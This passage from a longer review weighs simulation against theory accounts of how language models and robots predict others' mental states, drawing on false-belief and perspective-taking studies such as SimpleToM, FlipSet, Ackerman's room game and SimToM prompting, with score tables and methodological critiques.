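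Inverse planning can also be either simulation or the use of a theory, as Baker and colleagues conceded. In a program, unlike in a person, we can check which it is by inspecting the planner. The program is simulating if it interprets people with the same planner that chooses its own actions, and using a theory if it relies on a separate description of how people plan.

Cuzzolin suggests that when a machine has no evidence about an agent, it should use its own way of thinking to simulate that agent, and keep updating its model as it gains experience. A machine that did this should make more egocentric errors about strangers than about people it knows well, so a single test with unfamiliar characters would make it seem to rely on simulation more than it does.

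### What is a language model's own perspective?

Winfield's robot has a position, sensors and a controller, so it is clear what it means for the robot to rely on its own perspective. This is much less clear for a language model. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, argue that theory of mind presupposes a self and another who are separate but alike, and that we cannot assume people and language models are alike. A model has to learn about people from what they have written.

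The model's own perspective could be at least three things. It could be that of a reader who has seen the whole story, including what happened while a character was out of the room. It could be that of the assistant, the helpful and careful character that developers train most chat models to play. Or it could be the model's trained dispositions, meaning what it tends to choose when it has to make a choice itself. These may include habits that nobody intended and that the assistant would not mention if asked.

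The choice between them affects what simulation theory predicts. Suppose a story lists three tins on a shelf in this order: green, red and blue. Tom, who is nine, hides his sister's chocolate in the red tin and goes out. She moves it to the blue tin. He comes home wanting to steal a piece. What will he do first?

The correct answer is that Tom will open the red tin. If a model simulates Tom but fails to set aside what it has read, it will answer that he opens the blue one. If it projects the assistant's good manners onto Tom, it may answer that he asks his sister for a piece. And if it tends to pick the first item on any list, it may answer that he opens the green tin. Someone who tested only for "blue" would miss the simulation in a model that had projected its manners onto Tom.

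The reader's perspective also changes with the format of the test. Aoshima and Akiyama point out that a story often supplies facts that nobody would have in a live conversation, and that success with stories may not carry over to conversations. In a conversation, the assistant is a participant, and its private information is easier to identify. It may have developer instructions that the user cannot see, or have opened a file that the user hasn't. If it refers to "the figure on the second page" as though the user had the file open, it is making the "blue" mistake in a conversation.

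A model also has knowledge from training that appears nowhere in the story. If asked what a medieval sailor with bleeding gums will want to eat, it may answer lemons because it has the information, which the sailor doesn't have, that scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C.

If reuse is what matters, the model's dispositions are the best candidate for its own way of choosing. A good simulation would leave out anything the model has read in the story or learned in training that the character doesn't know. The assistant matters to the extent that further training has changed how the model chooses. Aoshima and Akiyama found that this training improved several models' general comprehension but tended to make them less accurate on the harder questions about characters' minds. That doesn't show that the assistant's perspective got in the way, but it is a reason to test a model before and after the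 further training rather than assume that both versions have the same perspective.

A model trained only to continue text is a harder case. It can continue a saint's diary or a burglar's, and it may have no stable preferences of its own. If it has none, simulation theory does not predict that it will project any particular quirks onto Tom.

### The errors to expect

The two methods should produce different errors in a system whose information and habits of choice we can identify. The last column of the table covers a system that relies on a shortcut and attributes no mental states.

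| Error and example | Simulation | Theory | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leakage of own knowledge.** The story reveals that a box marked "shoes" holds a book. Omar has seen only the label. What does he think is inside? | Sometimes "a book", when quarantine fails | "Shoes", unless the theory assumes that people know the truth | "Shoes" if the rule is to repeat the label, even when Omar cannot read |
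| **Transfer of own quirks.** A system that favours whatever comes first predicts which of two identical flats a stranger will rent | The first flat, until engineers remove the quirk | No preference, unless the theory lists this quirk as a fact about people | The first flat, but also the first answer to questions that have nothing to do with choosing |
| **Minds unlike its own.** A fairly good chess program predicts how a beginner and a champion will play | Both play about as well as the program does | Right for any kind of player the theory covers, and wrong for the rest | The commonest move in that position, whoever is playing |
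| **A gap in one kind of mental state.** A system predicts what people believe but not what they will regret | The system's own choices show nothing that works like regret | The theory has no principle about regret, whatever the system's own choices are like | The system fails when the story lacks familiar words such as "if only" |
| **Prediction without explanation.** Told that Lena expects rain, a system predicts that she will take an umbrella. It cannot say what she expects when she takes one | Likely, because the decision mechanism runs only from beliefs to actions | Less likely, because the same principles serve for both | Likely if the system has met only one of the two questions before |

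Leakage is the easiest error to look for, but it reveals the least about which method a machine uses, because a theory with a bad assumption also produces it. A simulator should make this error more often when its own information is harder to set aside. This prediction is of little use unless we know what makes information hard for a machine to set aside, and the causes may differ from those in people. People find vivid information hard to ignore, but a language model might be affected more by how often the story repeats the word "book".

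Testing whether a system's own quirks carry over into its predictions separates the methods better. Suitable quirks were hard to find in people, but an engineer can create one in a machine. She could train a system to prefer the left-hand option, without showing it any examples of people choosing, and then ask it which option a stranger will take. If the system predicts by reusing its own decision mechanism, its predictions should shift to the left too. If it uses a separate theory of people, they should not change.

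Training a network to choose the left-hand option may also alter its stored information about people, so its predictions about them could shift even if it used a theory. The shift is stronger evidence of simulation if the system still gives the same answers to factual questions about what people prefer.

We can measure the error with weaker minds by returning to Maya, with the basket of apples only ten steps beyond the box. With her β of 0.044, the chance that she thought the box held only oranges was 0.50. Now suppose a program interprets her using its own planner, which has a β of 0.44 and so is ten times as sensitive to wasted effort. If the other figures stay the same, the program puts the chance of her walking ten needless steps at about 0.01 instead of 0.39. It therefore treats her careless stroll as strong evidence of what she believes, and calculates a 0.97 chance that she thinks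 the box holds only oranges.

A program that uses a theory could make the same mistake if the theory overrated people, as Saxe thinks our own theories do. But if an engineer lowers the β that governs each program's own choices, the simulator's estimate will fall from 0.97 towards 0.50, while the theory-based program's estimate will stay at 0.97.

Stronger minds are hard to predict for a different reason. A program that plays fairly good chess cannot find a champion's best moves by simulating her, because if it could find them it would play them itself. A theory of champions won't supply the moves either, but it can include the fact that champions beat fairly good players. A program with that theory can therefore predict that the champion will win, even though it can't predict her moves. A program that only ran its own decision mechanism for both sides would expect an even game.

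A machine's mind may differ from a person's without being weaker or stronger. A language model can refer back to anything in the text it has been given, whereas a person who read the same pages last week has forgotten most of them. A model that simulated that person without adjusting for this difference would overestimate what they remember, even if it reasoned exactly as they do.

Gaps between what a system can do and what it can attribute to others suggest that it uses a theory. Wimmer's four-year-olds failed to credit another person with an inference they could draw themselves, and the same mismatch in a machine would also point to a theory. The opposite mismatch favours theory too. If a robot never runs low on power but correctly predicts that other robots will go and recharge, its prediction must draw on something other than its own experience. A simulation theorist can reply that the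 robot adopted a pretend desire to recharge and planned from there, but the robot would still have needed information about other robots to know which desire to adopt.

The mismatch between prediction and explanation is weaker evidence for simulation than the table suggests. A simulator can explain the umbrella by testing guesses about what Lena expects, and an inverse planning program also works through a list of possible beliefs. Both will fail if nobody supplies "she expects rain" as a possibility. A system that predicts well and explains badly may therefore just be bad at coming up with possible beliefs. The mismatch favours simulation only if the system still explains badly when given a good list, and even then a simulator that applied Bayes' rule would explain well.

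### Where the two views predict the same thing

A simulator with perfect quarantine makes no egocentric errors. It answers that Omar expects shoes and that Tom opens the red tin, as a machine using a good theory would. A high score therefore doesn't count against simulation. If a new version of a model stops making egocentric errors, its developers may have improved its quarantine without changing its method.

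A theory can also contain an egocentric default, as Leslie's does. A machine built on such a theory would answer "a book" when it failed to suppress the default, so counting wrong answers would not distinguish it from a leaky simulator. The errors might differ between methods if the machine's own information were wrong. The simulator and the machine with the egocentric default would both attribute the mistaken belief to Omar, but a machine whose theory assumed that other people were better informed than itself would not.

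The two methods are also hard to tell apart in a language model because its training text shaped both its own choices and whatever theory of people it contains. For example, psychologists have written a great deal about people who ask too much for mugs they own. A model might predict the high price because it has stored this finding, or because it has picked up from human writing a tendency to ask for more itself. The human quirks that Stich and Nichols hoped would settle the dispute are therefore poor tests of a model. A better test uses a quirk that the model has and people don't. If the model wrongly predicts that a stranger will share the quirk, that error is evidence for simulation.

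The hardest case to classify is a robot that predicts others with a copy of its own controller. Winfield's simulator contains an exact copy, so the robot makes the same mistakes in predicting another robot as it would by reusing the controller itself. The copy is a separate store under Stich and Nichols's test of location, so the robot has a theory, but a second mechanism of the same type may count as reuse under Hurley's test. The robot's errors can't show which classification is right as long as the two programs are identical. If an engineer changes the controller and the copy doesn't update, the robot will act in the new way but expect others to act in the old way.

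## Do language models make the errors that either view predicts?

If a language model predicts people by simulation, facts that the model knows and a character doesn't should sometimes affect its answers. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot tested for this in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind in AI (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). The test used Birch and Bloom's task, in which a girl leaves her violin in the blue container, and her sister moves the violin and then rearranges all four containers.

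Yongsatianchot ran 1,350 trials on OpenAI models. GPT-5 put the chance that the girl would look first in the blue container at about 100%, whether or not it was told where the violin really was. This held at all three settings for how much the model reasons before answering. Birch and Bloom's participants put the chance between 59% and 71%, depending on what they knew.

GPT-5 shows no curse of knowledge on this task. That counts against leaky quarantine, in which a simulator's own knowledge gets into the simulation, and equally against an egocentric default like Leslie's, in which one assumes that others share one's beliefs. GPT-5 could still be simulating the character, applying a theory, or taking the shortcut of naming the place where she left the violin.

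The older models made two kinds of mistake. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12% to 35% and spread the rest around, as if it had been asked where the violin might be. This resembles the three-year-old's error. GPT-4o did better when it was told the violin's new place (about 77% for blue) than when it was told only that the violin had moved (43%), the opposite of a curse of knowledge. When it was told the new place and still went wrong, it gave 100% to whichever container now stood in the blue one's old spot. That was the red container even in stories where the violin was in the purple one, so leakage is a poor explanation. GPT-4o's answers seem to rest on the assumption that people remember a position rather than a container, which is the kind of mistake a false theory would produce.

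Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how average people would do on the task. GPT-5 predicted that people would give the blue container 80% to 85%. If it had answered the question itself and attributed that answer to them, its prediction would have been 100%, so it must have used some information about people. That information seems to have come from research findings, which appeared in about half of its reasoning traces, such as the finding that 80% to 90% of people choose the original container. Those findings mostly come from tasks with two containers, which may be why the estimate was too high. Goldman's kind of simulator, which corrects its result with stored facts, could have produced the same estimate.

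The traces also show that GPT-5 has learned the psychology of this task well, so the task is a weak test of what the model would do elsewhere.

### The mouldy crisps

Leakage reappears in less familiar stories. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and approved by three human checkers. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions. For this one, they are whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying, if she did, was reasonable.

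The latest version of the study covers 21 models. Guessing would give 50% on every question.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 15.3% is far below what guessing would produce, so GPT-4o was consistently judging Mary's behaviour as if she knew what the reader knows, although it had said that she didn't. A newer model, OpenAI's o1, scored 58.8% on the second question, well below the earlier o1-preview.

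A leaky simulator would make this error, because it would imagine being Mary without setting aside its own knowledge of the mould, and so decide to report it. The first question needs no simulation, because the model only has to notice that nobody can see into a sealed can. GPT-4o wrote out a similar leak when reasoning about a story in which Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox. Asked to think step by step about what Emily's neighbour would do, the model reasoned that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake was there, would keep away, although nothing in the story gives the neighbour any reason to suspect a snake.

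Reporting mould and avoiding snakes are also what a careful assistant would recommend, so the models may have projected the assistant's good sense onto Mary rather than the reader's knowledge. Stories in which the hidden fact would tempt people to behave badly could distinguish between these explanations.

Theory theory does not easily explain this gap. A system that has the belief-desire generalisation and correctly infers that Mary doesn't know about the mould should predict that she will pay. The models can take this step when something prompts them to. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its answer to the first question, its score on the second rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. So the model seems to have the principle, or something that works like it, but often fails to apply it to a belief it could identify if asked. Scores also varied greatly between kinds of story, which is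 hard to explain if the model applies one general principle to all of them.

These models name the mental state easily but have trouble predicting the action. Gordon would expect the reverse, because on his account a simulator can predict an action without naming a mental state.

### Estimating what students find hard

Mary lacks a single fact, which the story states. It is much harder to list what a student is missing when she struggles with an exam, because she lacks a skill. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to estimate how difficult people would find questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The real difficulties came from trials with students.

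The researchers compared the two rankings of the questions using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The average across models was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, with 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. Models did better on SAT mathematics (0.41 on average) than on medicine (0.13). They generally rated the questions as easier than students found them, and the stronger models agreed with one another more than with the students.

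Either simulation or theory could produce this error. A simulator that is good at exams would find most questions easy and expect students to find them easy too, which is the curse of knowledge that GPT-5 avoided with the violin. Li and colleagues made the error harder to avoid by showing the models the correct answer to each question, so a simulator had to set aside the answer as well as its own ability. A model using a theory that overestimates people's abilities would also underestimate how hard the exams are for students.

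Li and colleagues collected evidence that bears more directly on simulation. If a model judges a question's difficulty by how hard the question is for the model itself, it should more often get the questions it rates as hard wrong. The researchers had the models take the exams without the answers and found that the difficulty ratings barely predicted which questions a model would fail. The ratings must therefore come mostly from something other than the model's own difficulty with the questions.

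They also treated the models as a class of students and worked out how hard each question was for that class, using a standard formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and the chance falls as the difficulty rises. Fitting this formula to all the answers gives each question a difficulty for machines. These difficulties matched the difficulties for students even less well than the models' explicit estimates did. The estimates therefore contain information about what students find hard that the models' own mistakes don't provide, which favours stored knowledge over simulation. The comparison is a little unfair to simulation, because when nearly every model gets a question right, the answers give little information for ranking its difficulty.

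A good simulator should also be able to imagine being a weaker student. When Li and colleagues told the models to play weak, average and strong students, the effect on their estimates was erratic. The models' accuracy when they sat the exams in these roles typically changed by less than one percentage point, according to The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand*. They kept giving right answers while playing students who would have got them wrong. Averaging a model's estimates across the roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47, but averaging noisy estimates usually helps, however they were produced.

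This resembles the error of the simulating chess program, which predicts that beginners will play as well as it does. But language models evidently store some facts about students and use them poorly.

### The monkey behind the card

Egocentric errors can also concern what someone sees. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, tested 103 publicly available models that take in pictures as well as text. Their test, FlipSet, shows a white card with a few printed characters and a toy monkey on the far side of it. The model has to choose what the monkey sees. If the card reads "81", the options are "18", which Wang and colleagues count as correct, "81", the camera's view, and two other numbers.

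Models chose the correct answer 8.96% of the time on average, where guessing would give 25%. The best model reached 33.9%. Models chose the camera's view in 75.88% of all answers, or about 83% of the wrong ones.

The answer key has a problem that casts doubt on these numbers, which look like overwhelming evidence of egocentric bias. It assumes that the monkey sees the characters after a half-turn, so that "d" becomes "p" and "nod" becomes "pou". That would be right if the card lay flat on a table between the camera and the monkey, as when a 6 looks like a 9 from the other side. But in FlipSet's pictures the card stands upright on the floor with the monkey behind it. The monkey would see the blank back of the card or, if the ink showed through, a mirror image, in which "d" becomes "b".

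At least one model lost marks for this reason. When shown a card with the letter "q", DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat answered that it would look like a "p" from the opposite side, which is the correct mirror image, but the answer key has "b". Another model, deepseek-vl2, noted that the monkey was looking at the back of the card but chose "81", reasoning that the number doesn't change.

The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of whether the models can take the monkey's point of view. The share of camera-view answers is better evidence, because the camera's view is generally wrong for a mirror image too. But if the card looks blank from behind, none of the four answers is right, and a model may for that reason choose what is printed on the card.

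Wang and colleagues also gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same pictures. In 90.4% of cases, the models recognised that the monkey's view differed from the camera's. When asked to rotate the characters, with no monkey involved, they scored 26.1%, about what guessing would give. On the full task they scored 10.3%. A model that scores 26.1% on rotation can hardly rotate at all, so this doesn't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models have both of the necessary abilities but can't combine them. The models that rotated better also did better on the full task (a correlation of 0.746), as one would expect if the key makes the full task mainly a test of rotation.

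A simulator that could not work out the monkey's view might well give its own instead. A model that has no method for attributing views and simply reads out any text it finds in a picture might well make the same error. FlipSet's results don't show which of these is happening. They do repeat the pattern from the Pringles story, in which models recognise that someone else is in a different position and then answer as if that made no difference.

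### What the word "thinks" does

A model that reads out the text on the card is using a shortcut. True-belief controls, in which the character watches the object move, can expose shortcuts in false-belief stories. A simulator should find these controls easy even if it fails to quarantine its own knowledge, because the character shares that knowledge. A theorizer should also handle them, because people usually believe what they see. So neither view predicts the errors of a model that does well on false beliefs and badly on true ones.

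Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found many such errors. They tested 17 open-weight models on 192 versions of 12 stories. In half of the versions the character is away when someone moves the object, and in the rest she is watching. The last sentence also varies, describing either where she thinks the object is or where she goes to get it. The model's prediction is whichever of the two places it gives the higher probability as the next word.

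Three versions of the language model OLMo 2 illustrate the effect. The table shows how often each version named the object's old location, as calculated from the published accuracies. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and the results are from before the models were further trained to be assistants.

| Size and wording | Character was away (old place is right) | Character was watching (old place is wrong) |
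|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, "goes to get" | 4% | 0% |
| 7 billion, "thinks" | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion, "goes to get" | 54% | 10% |
| 13 billion, "thinks" | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion, "goes to get" | 83% | 25% |
| 32 billion, "thinks" | 98% | 65% |

When the story used "goes to get", the smallest of the three models nearly always named the place where the object really was, as a three-year-old would. When it used "thinks", the middle model usually named the old place, even if the character had just watched the object being moved. A tester who used only false-belief stories with the word "thinks" would score this model at 94%. With the controls included, its accuracy falls to 56%, not much better than chance.

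Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace the effect to how people use the verb "think". Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the shop" usually has some doubt about it, or she would have said that Alex knows. Models trained on human writing may learn to expect a mistake after "thinks". The researchers know that OLMo 2's training text did not include these stories, so the model can't have memorised the answers, but it may still have learned the general pattern of Sally-Anne stories. Larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Training models as assistants weakened the verb's effect somewhat. Training them to reason strengthened it, although the test didn't let them write out their reasoning before answering.

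People also use this shortcut to some extent. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, compared 41 models with 613 people on the same stories, and both were more inclined to attribute a false belief after a verb like "thinks". The effect was about as large for people as for a typical model, but people took more of the other information into account. They answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, against 74.5% for the best models and 56.4% for the average one. Only 14 of the 41 models gave reliably different answers depending on what the character had seen.

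This complicates the comparison with simulation and theory. People are also swayed by the verb, and they presumably have some method of attributing beliefs, so a model that is swayed by it could have a method too. With either wording, the 32-billion version in the table names the old place much more often when the character was away than when she was watching, so it evidently takes some account of what she saw. The 13-billion version's answers when the wording is "thinks" leave little for a method to explain.

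### Apples and films

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that Yale researchers built and ran on GPT-4o in November 2024. They wanted to know whether the model's answers were coherent, abstract and consistent, the three marks of a theory, even if its theory of people was quite unlike ours.

They began with a small world much like Maya's. Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each may hold apples, oranges or both. The researchers asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open for each of the 243 combinations of what the containers held, what he believed and what he liked. They then compared its answers with those of several simple programs. The closest match was a program that takes account of beliefs, desires and effort together, which suggests that GPT-4o's answers were fairly coherent.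 The match is less impressive because that program predicts the nearby box 85% of the time, but a rule that always predicts the box matched GPT-4o less well.

To test for abstractness, Muchovej and colleagues translated every combination into a second world. In this one, Jason is at a foreign film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each may be an action film, a romance or both. The earlier film corresponds to the nearby box, and the later film to the distant basket. If GPT-4o uses one abstract theory, the correlations between its answers in the two worlds should be close to 1.

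| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| What Jason will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes, given his action and desires | 0.78 |
| What he wants, given his action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Both his beliefs and his desires, given his action | 0.39 |

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract theory of mind. But a simulator, or someone with a very good theory, might also fail this test. The two worlds have the same logical structure, but walking fifty steps takes less than a minute, while seeing the later film means waiting another 85 minutes. A person who would cross a room to avoid oranges might sit through a romance rather than wait that long. Anyone who simulated Jason would therefore predict different decisions in the two worlds, and so would anyone whose theory included people's dislike of waiting. Because the human-like program chooses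 the distant option only 15% of the time, changing a modest number of those predictions could reduce the correlation a good deal.

Differences in time and effort are a less convincing explanation for the result on desires. If Jason passes up a romance and waits 85 minutes for an action film, that should be even stronger evidence of what he likes than a walk across a room. The inference should differ in strength between the worlds, but not in direction. GPT-4o may also have used different priors in the two worlds, for instance that a man called Jason prefers action films, with no similar prior about fruit. A theory theorist could allow for that, since a prior is part of the inference. Even so, 0.18 is very low for a system that is supposed to apply the same principles in both worlds.

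The consistency test is harder to explain away on either view, because it compares GPT-4o's answers within a single world. Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o the beliefs or desires it had inferred from an action and asked what Jason would do. Often it did not predict that action. GPT-4o also failed a stricter check, which used Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should have inferred from its own predictions.

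A system that used the same theory for prediction and explanation would pass the first check. So would a simulator that explains actions by trying out guesses and keeping one that leads to the right decision, because that process already includes the check. GPT-4o was therefore not reliably doing either. It could still have simulated Jason to predict his actions and explained them by some unrelated method, or it could have learned the two kinds of question separately.

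Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to give similar results, but they tested only the May 2024 version of this one. Later models do better on many tests of this kind, including a game devised by Christopher Ackerman.

### Other people's ignorance and one's own

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested models with a game in which they have to act on what they work out about people instead of describing it. The model is one of several players in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. Players put objects in the containers, move them, leave and come back. Then one player has to name what is in a container, and a right answer earns that player's team a point. Before that, the model can ask someone what is in the container, tell someone, or pass. The penalty for asking or telling is half a point.

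If the model's teammate saw an apple go into the bag and left before someone swapped it for a ball, the model should tell him about the ball when he has to answer. If he saw the swap, the model should pass. If the model itself saw an apple go into the box and then left while others stayed behind, it should ask its teammate when it has to answer, because the contents may have changed.

Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. The people did about equally well on every part of the game. When models had to act without writing a reasoning trace, those older than GPT-5 mostly failed every part. Several later ones matched people at judging what a teammate knew, but none did much better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 98.3% on the teammate's knowledge and 50.0% on their own, the score a model gets by making the same choice every time.

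To find out which part of the task was difficult, Ackerman changed it for the more capable models. In one variation, they only had to say who knew what was in the container. In another, they were given a list of what each player knew or believed instead of the story.

| Task, without a reasoning trace | Own ignorance | Teammate's ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an action after reading the story | 53.2% | 89.3% |
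| Say who knows, after reading the story | 61.5% | 95.0% |
| Choose an action after reading the list | 91.9% | 98.1% |

The middle row is the best evidence, because the result in the first row may reflect a gamble. A model gets half a point if it asks its teammate and is told the truth, but a full point if it passes and the object is still there. Passing is therefore the better choice whenever the chance that nobody has touched the box is above one half, and the story doesn't mention anyone touching it. A gamble can't explain the middle row, where models only had to say whether they knew for certain and still did much worse on questions about themselves.

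This is a problem for Goldman's version of simulation theory. On his account, a simulator has to introspect before it can understand anyone else, so it should read itself at least as well as it reads others. These models recognise a teammate's ignorance nearly every time but usually miss their own, so they can't be recognising a teammate's ignorance by first recognising their own.

Gordon's version has much less trouble with this error. To find out what it believes, his simulator asks whether there is an apple in the box, remembers one going in, and answers yes. Nothing in this procedure prompts it to wonder whether the fact is out of date. The simulator treats a teammate as ignorant by disconnecting a fact that it would otherwise use. It never saw what happened after it left, so it has no such fact to disconnect when the question is about itself. Gordon's account therefore almost predicts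 the error. That doesn't make the account true of these models, since nothing in the game shows that they judge their teammates by simulation.

The result also fits poorly with Gopnik's view that children apply one theory to themselves and to other people. A model that used the principle "people don't know what happened while they were out of the room" should apply it to itself too.

Goldman could make two replies. One is that the "you" in the story may not be the model in any sense relevant to introspection. The model has never been in a room with a box, and it gets what "you" saw and what the teammate saw from the same text. If "you" is not the model, the game tests whether a model can take the perspective of a character called "you", and gives little evidence of whether it can recognise its own states.

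The other reply is that the two cases being compared don't match. The story describes the swap that the teammate missed, but it doesn't describe what happened while the model was outside, so the model has to imagine that something might have happened. Noticing a described event is probably easier than allowing for an unmentioned one. A fairer comparison would ask about a teammate who left the room along with the model, so that neither could know what happened next.

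Accuracy also fell when a story contained more changes in what the players knew or believed, but extra events that changed nobody's knowledge had little consistent effect. A model using a simple surface rule would not be expected to show this difference, so the better models do seem to keep track of which teammates know what.

But the models also tend to treat anyone who has left the room as mistaken. In one story, Claude Opus 4.6 saw an orange go into the bag while its teammate was watching. The teammate then left, and nothing in the bag changed, but the model still gave up half a point to tell him about the orange. It scored 60.0% on stories that contrast true beliefs with false ones, while GPT-5.2-chat scored 98.3%. OLMo 2 failed in much the same way on true-belief controls, but Claude Opus 4.6 is far more capable and made the error without the word "thinks" to trigger it. An assistant's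 habit of offering information could also explain the error.

When Ackerman let the models write a reasoning trace, the best did nearly perfectly on every part of the game, and several matched people at recognising their own ignorance. In these traces, models that called themselves "you", as the story did, failed more often than those that switched to "I". Very frequent use of "I" was also associated with failure, in traces where the model repeatedly claimed to know what was in the box.

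## What do prompts and internal measurements reveal about the method used?

In Ackerman's game, models did much better when they wrote a reasoning trace, so what a model writes before it answers can strongly affect its performance. Some researchers have therefore tried to make models simulate by prompting them to take a character's point of view. Others have looked for signs of simulation in models' internal representations. Outside researchers can do this only with models whose weights are public, so most of this evidence comes from models that are smaller or older than the best ones of 2026.

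### Removing what the character doesn't know

Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice*, developed a method called SimToM, which they based on simulation theory and tested on models from 2023. Suppose Jim puts a ball in a box, and Avi moves it to a basket while Jim isn't looking. SimToM uses two prompts:

1. The first gives the model the whole story and asks which events Jim knows about. The model should answer that Jim put the ball in the box.
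2. The second gives the model only those events and asks where Jim thinks the ball is.

The table shows accuracy on false-belief questions from the collections BigToM, which has everyday stories, and ToMi, whose stories follow the Sally-Anne pattern. Guessing would give 50%, but the Llama models often declined to answer, which lowers their scores.

| Model | BigToM, plain question | BigToM, SimToM | ToMi, plain question | ToMi, SimToM |
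|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.5% | 70.5% | 28.3% | 40.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.3% | 61.8% | 39.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.0% | 70.5% | 67.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4 | 89.0% | 92.0% | 25.5% | 87.8% |

GPT-4's gain on ToMi is the largest, but most of it doesn't depend on taking Jim's perspective. When Wilf and colleagues just asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, it scored 74.3%.

The second prompt quarantines the model's knowledge almost perfectly, because the basket can't affect the answer of a model that hasn't read about it. The gains therefore suggest that these models had trouble setting aside the rest of the story. A simulator that quarantines its own knowledge poorly would have this trouble, but so would a system with an egocentric default like the one Leslie proposes.

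SimToM's first prompt is harder to call simulation. "Which events does Jim know about?" is a question about a mental state, and the model has to answer it before it can simulate anything. The obvious way to answer it is to apply a principle, such as that people know what they have done and seen. This step also seems to be the difficult one. When Wilf and colleagues paid four people to do the filtering for a sample of the stories, GPT-3.5 answered 96% of the false-belief questions correctly in both collections.

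A simulation theorist can reply that choosing the pretend inputs was always a separate step, and that Goldman allows stored knowledge to help with it. But then simulation contributes very little to the answer. Once the model has removed Avi's move, only one place remains in Jim's story, and the model can answer "the box" by repeating it.

Wilf and colleagues also used a single prompt to tell GPT-3.5 to list what the character knows and then imagine being the character. This was an explicit request for simulation, but the prompt still included the whole story. GPT-3.5 scored 50.8% on BigToM and 58.8% on ToMi, where it had scored 67.3% with the plain question. Hiding part of the text evidently helped much more than the instruction to imagine.

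Real situations often require a simulator to add information as well as remove it. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about everyday accounts such as blog posts. In one, a blogger wondered why a love interest hadn't answered a message. Writing from that person's point of view, GPT-3.5 inferred from a passing mention of studying that schoolwork might have come first. This inference helped it answer correctly, but in other cases it made up a perspective that the text didn't support. Supplying unstated beliefs and desires is closer to what simulation theorists describe, and SimToM did it unreliably.

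### Putting ourselves in Sally's shoes

SimToM is suited to stories in which something changes while a character isn't looking. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, wanted a method that would also work for emotions, desires and intentions. They started the model's answer with "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes" and had the model continue from there, a technique called prefilling. They compared this with asking a plain question and with starting the answer with "Let's think step-by-step". The questions, about conversations and short narratives, had four options each, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

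| Material and model | Plain question | "Step-by-step" | "Shoes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, Mistral 7B | 65.5% | 65.1% | 67.6% |
| Conversations, Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Conversations, Llama 3 70B | 81.4% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| Narratives, Mistral 7B | 49.3% | 48.1% | 52.1% |
| Narratives, Llama 3 8B | 49.2% | 54.6% | 59.2% |
| Narratives, Llama 3 70B | 66.0% | 61.3% | 68.0% |

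Starting the answer with the sentence about shoes always helped, but only Llama 3 8B gained more than two or three percentage points. Even in that model, most of the gain on conversations came from getting it to reason at all. OpenAI doesn't let users write the start of an answer, so Shinoda and colleagues put the sentence in the prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. It didn't improve either model's average score, and it lowered GPT-4o mini's score on narratives from 60.2% to 56.3%.

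If the sentence improved quarantine, it should help most when someone is mistaken. Some of the questions ask what one speaker thinks about the other's state of mind, so they can be used to check this. Llama 3 8B gained 17.7 points when the first speaker was right about the second and 17.8 when she was wrong. The 70B model gained 4.4 and 4.3 points. Only Mistral showed the expected pattern, with no gain on true beliefs and a gain of 4.3 points on false ones. The sentence seems to have helped the two Llama models more generally.

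Including the person's name mattered. When the answer began "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes", Llama 3 8B's accuracy on conversations fell from 62.8% to 29.4%. With the clumsier "shoes of others", it scored 16.2%, well below chance. The model may need to take a particular person's perspective, but a score that low suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

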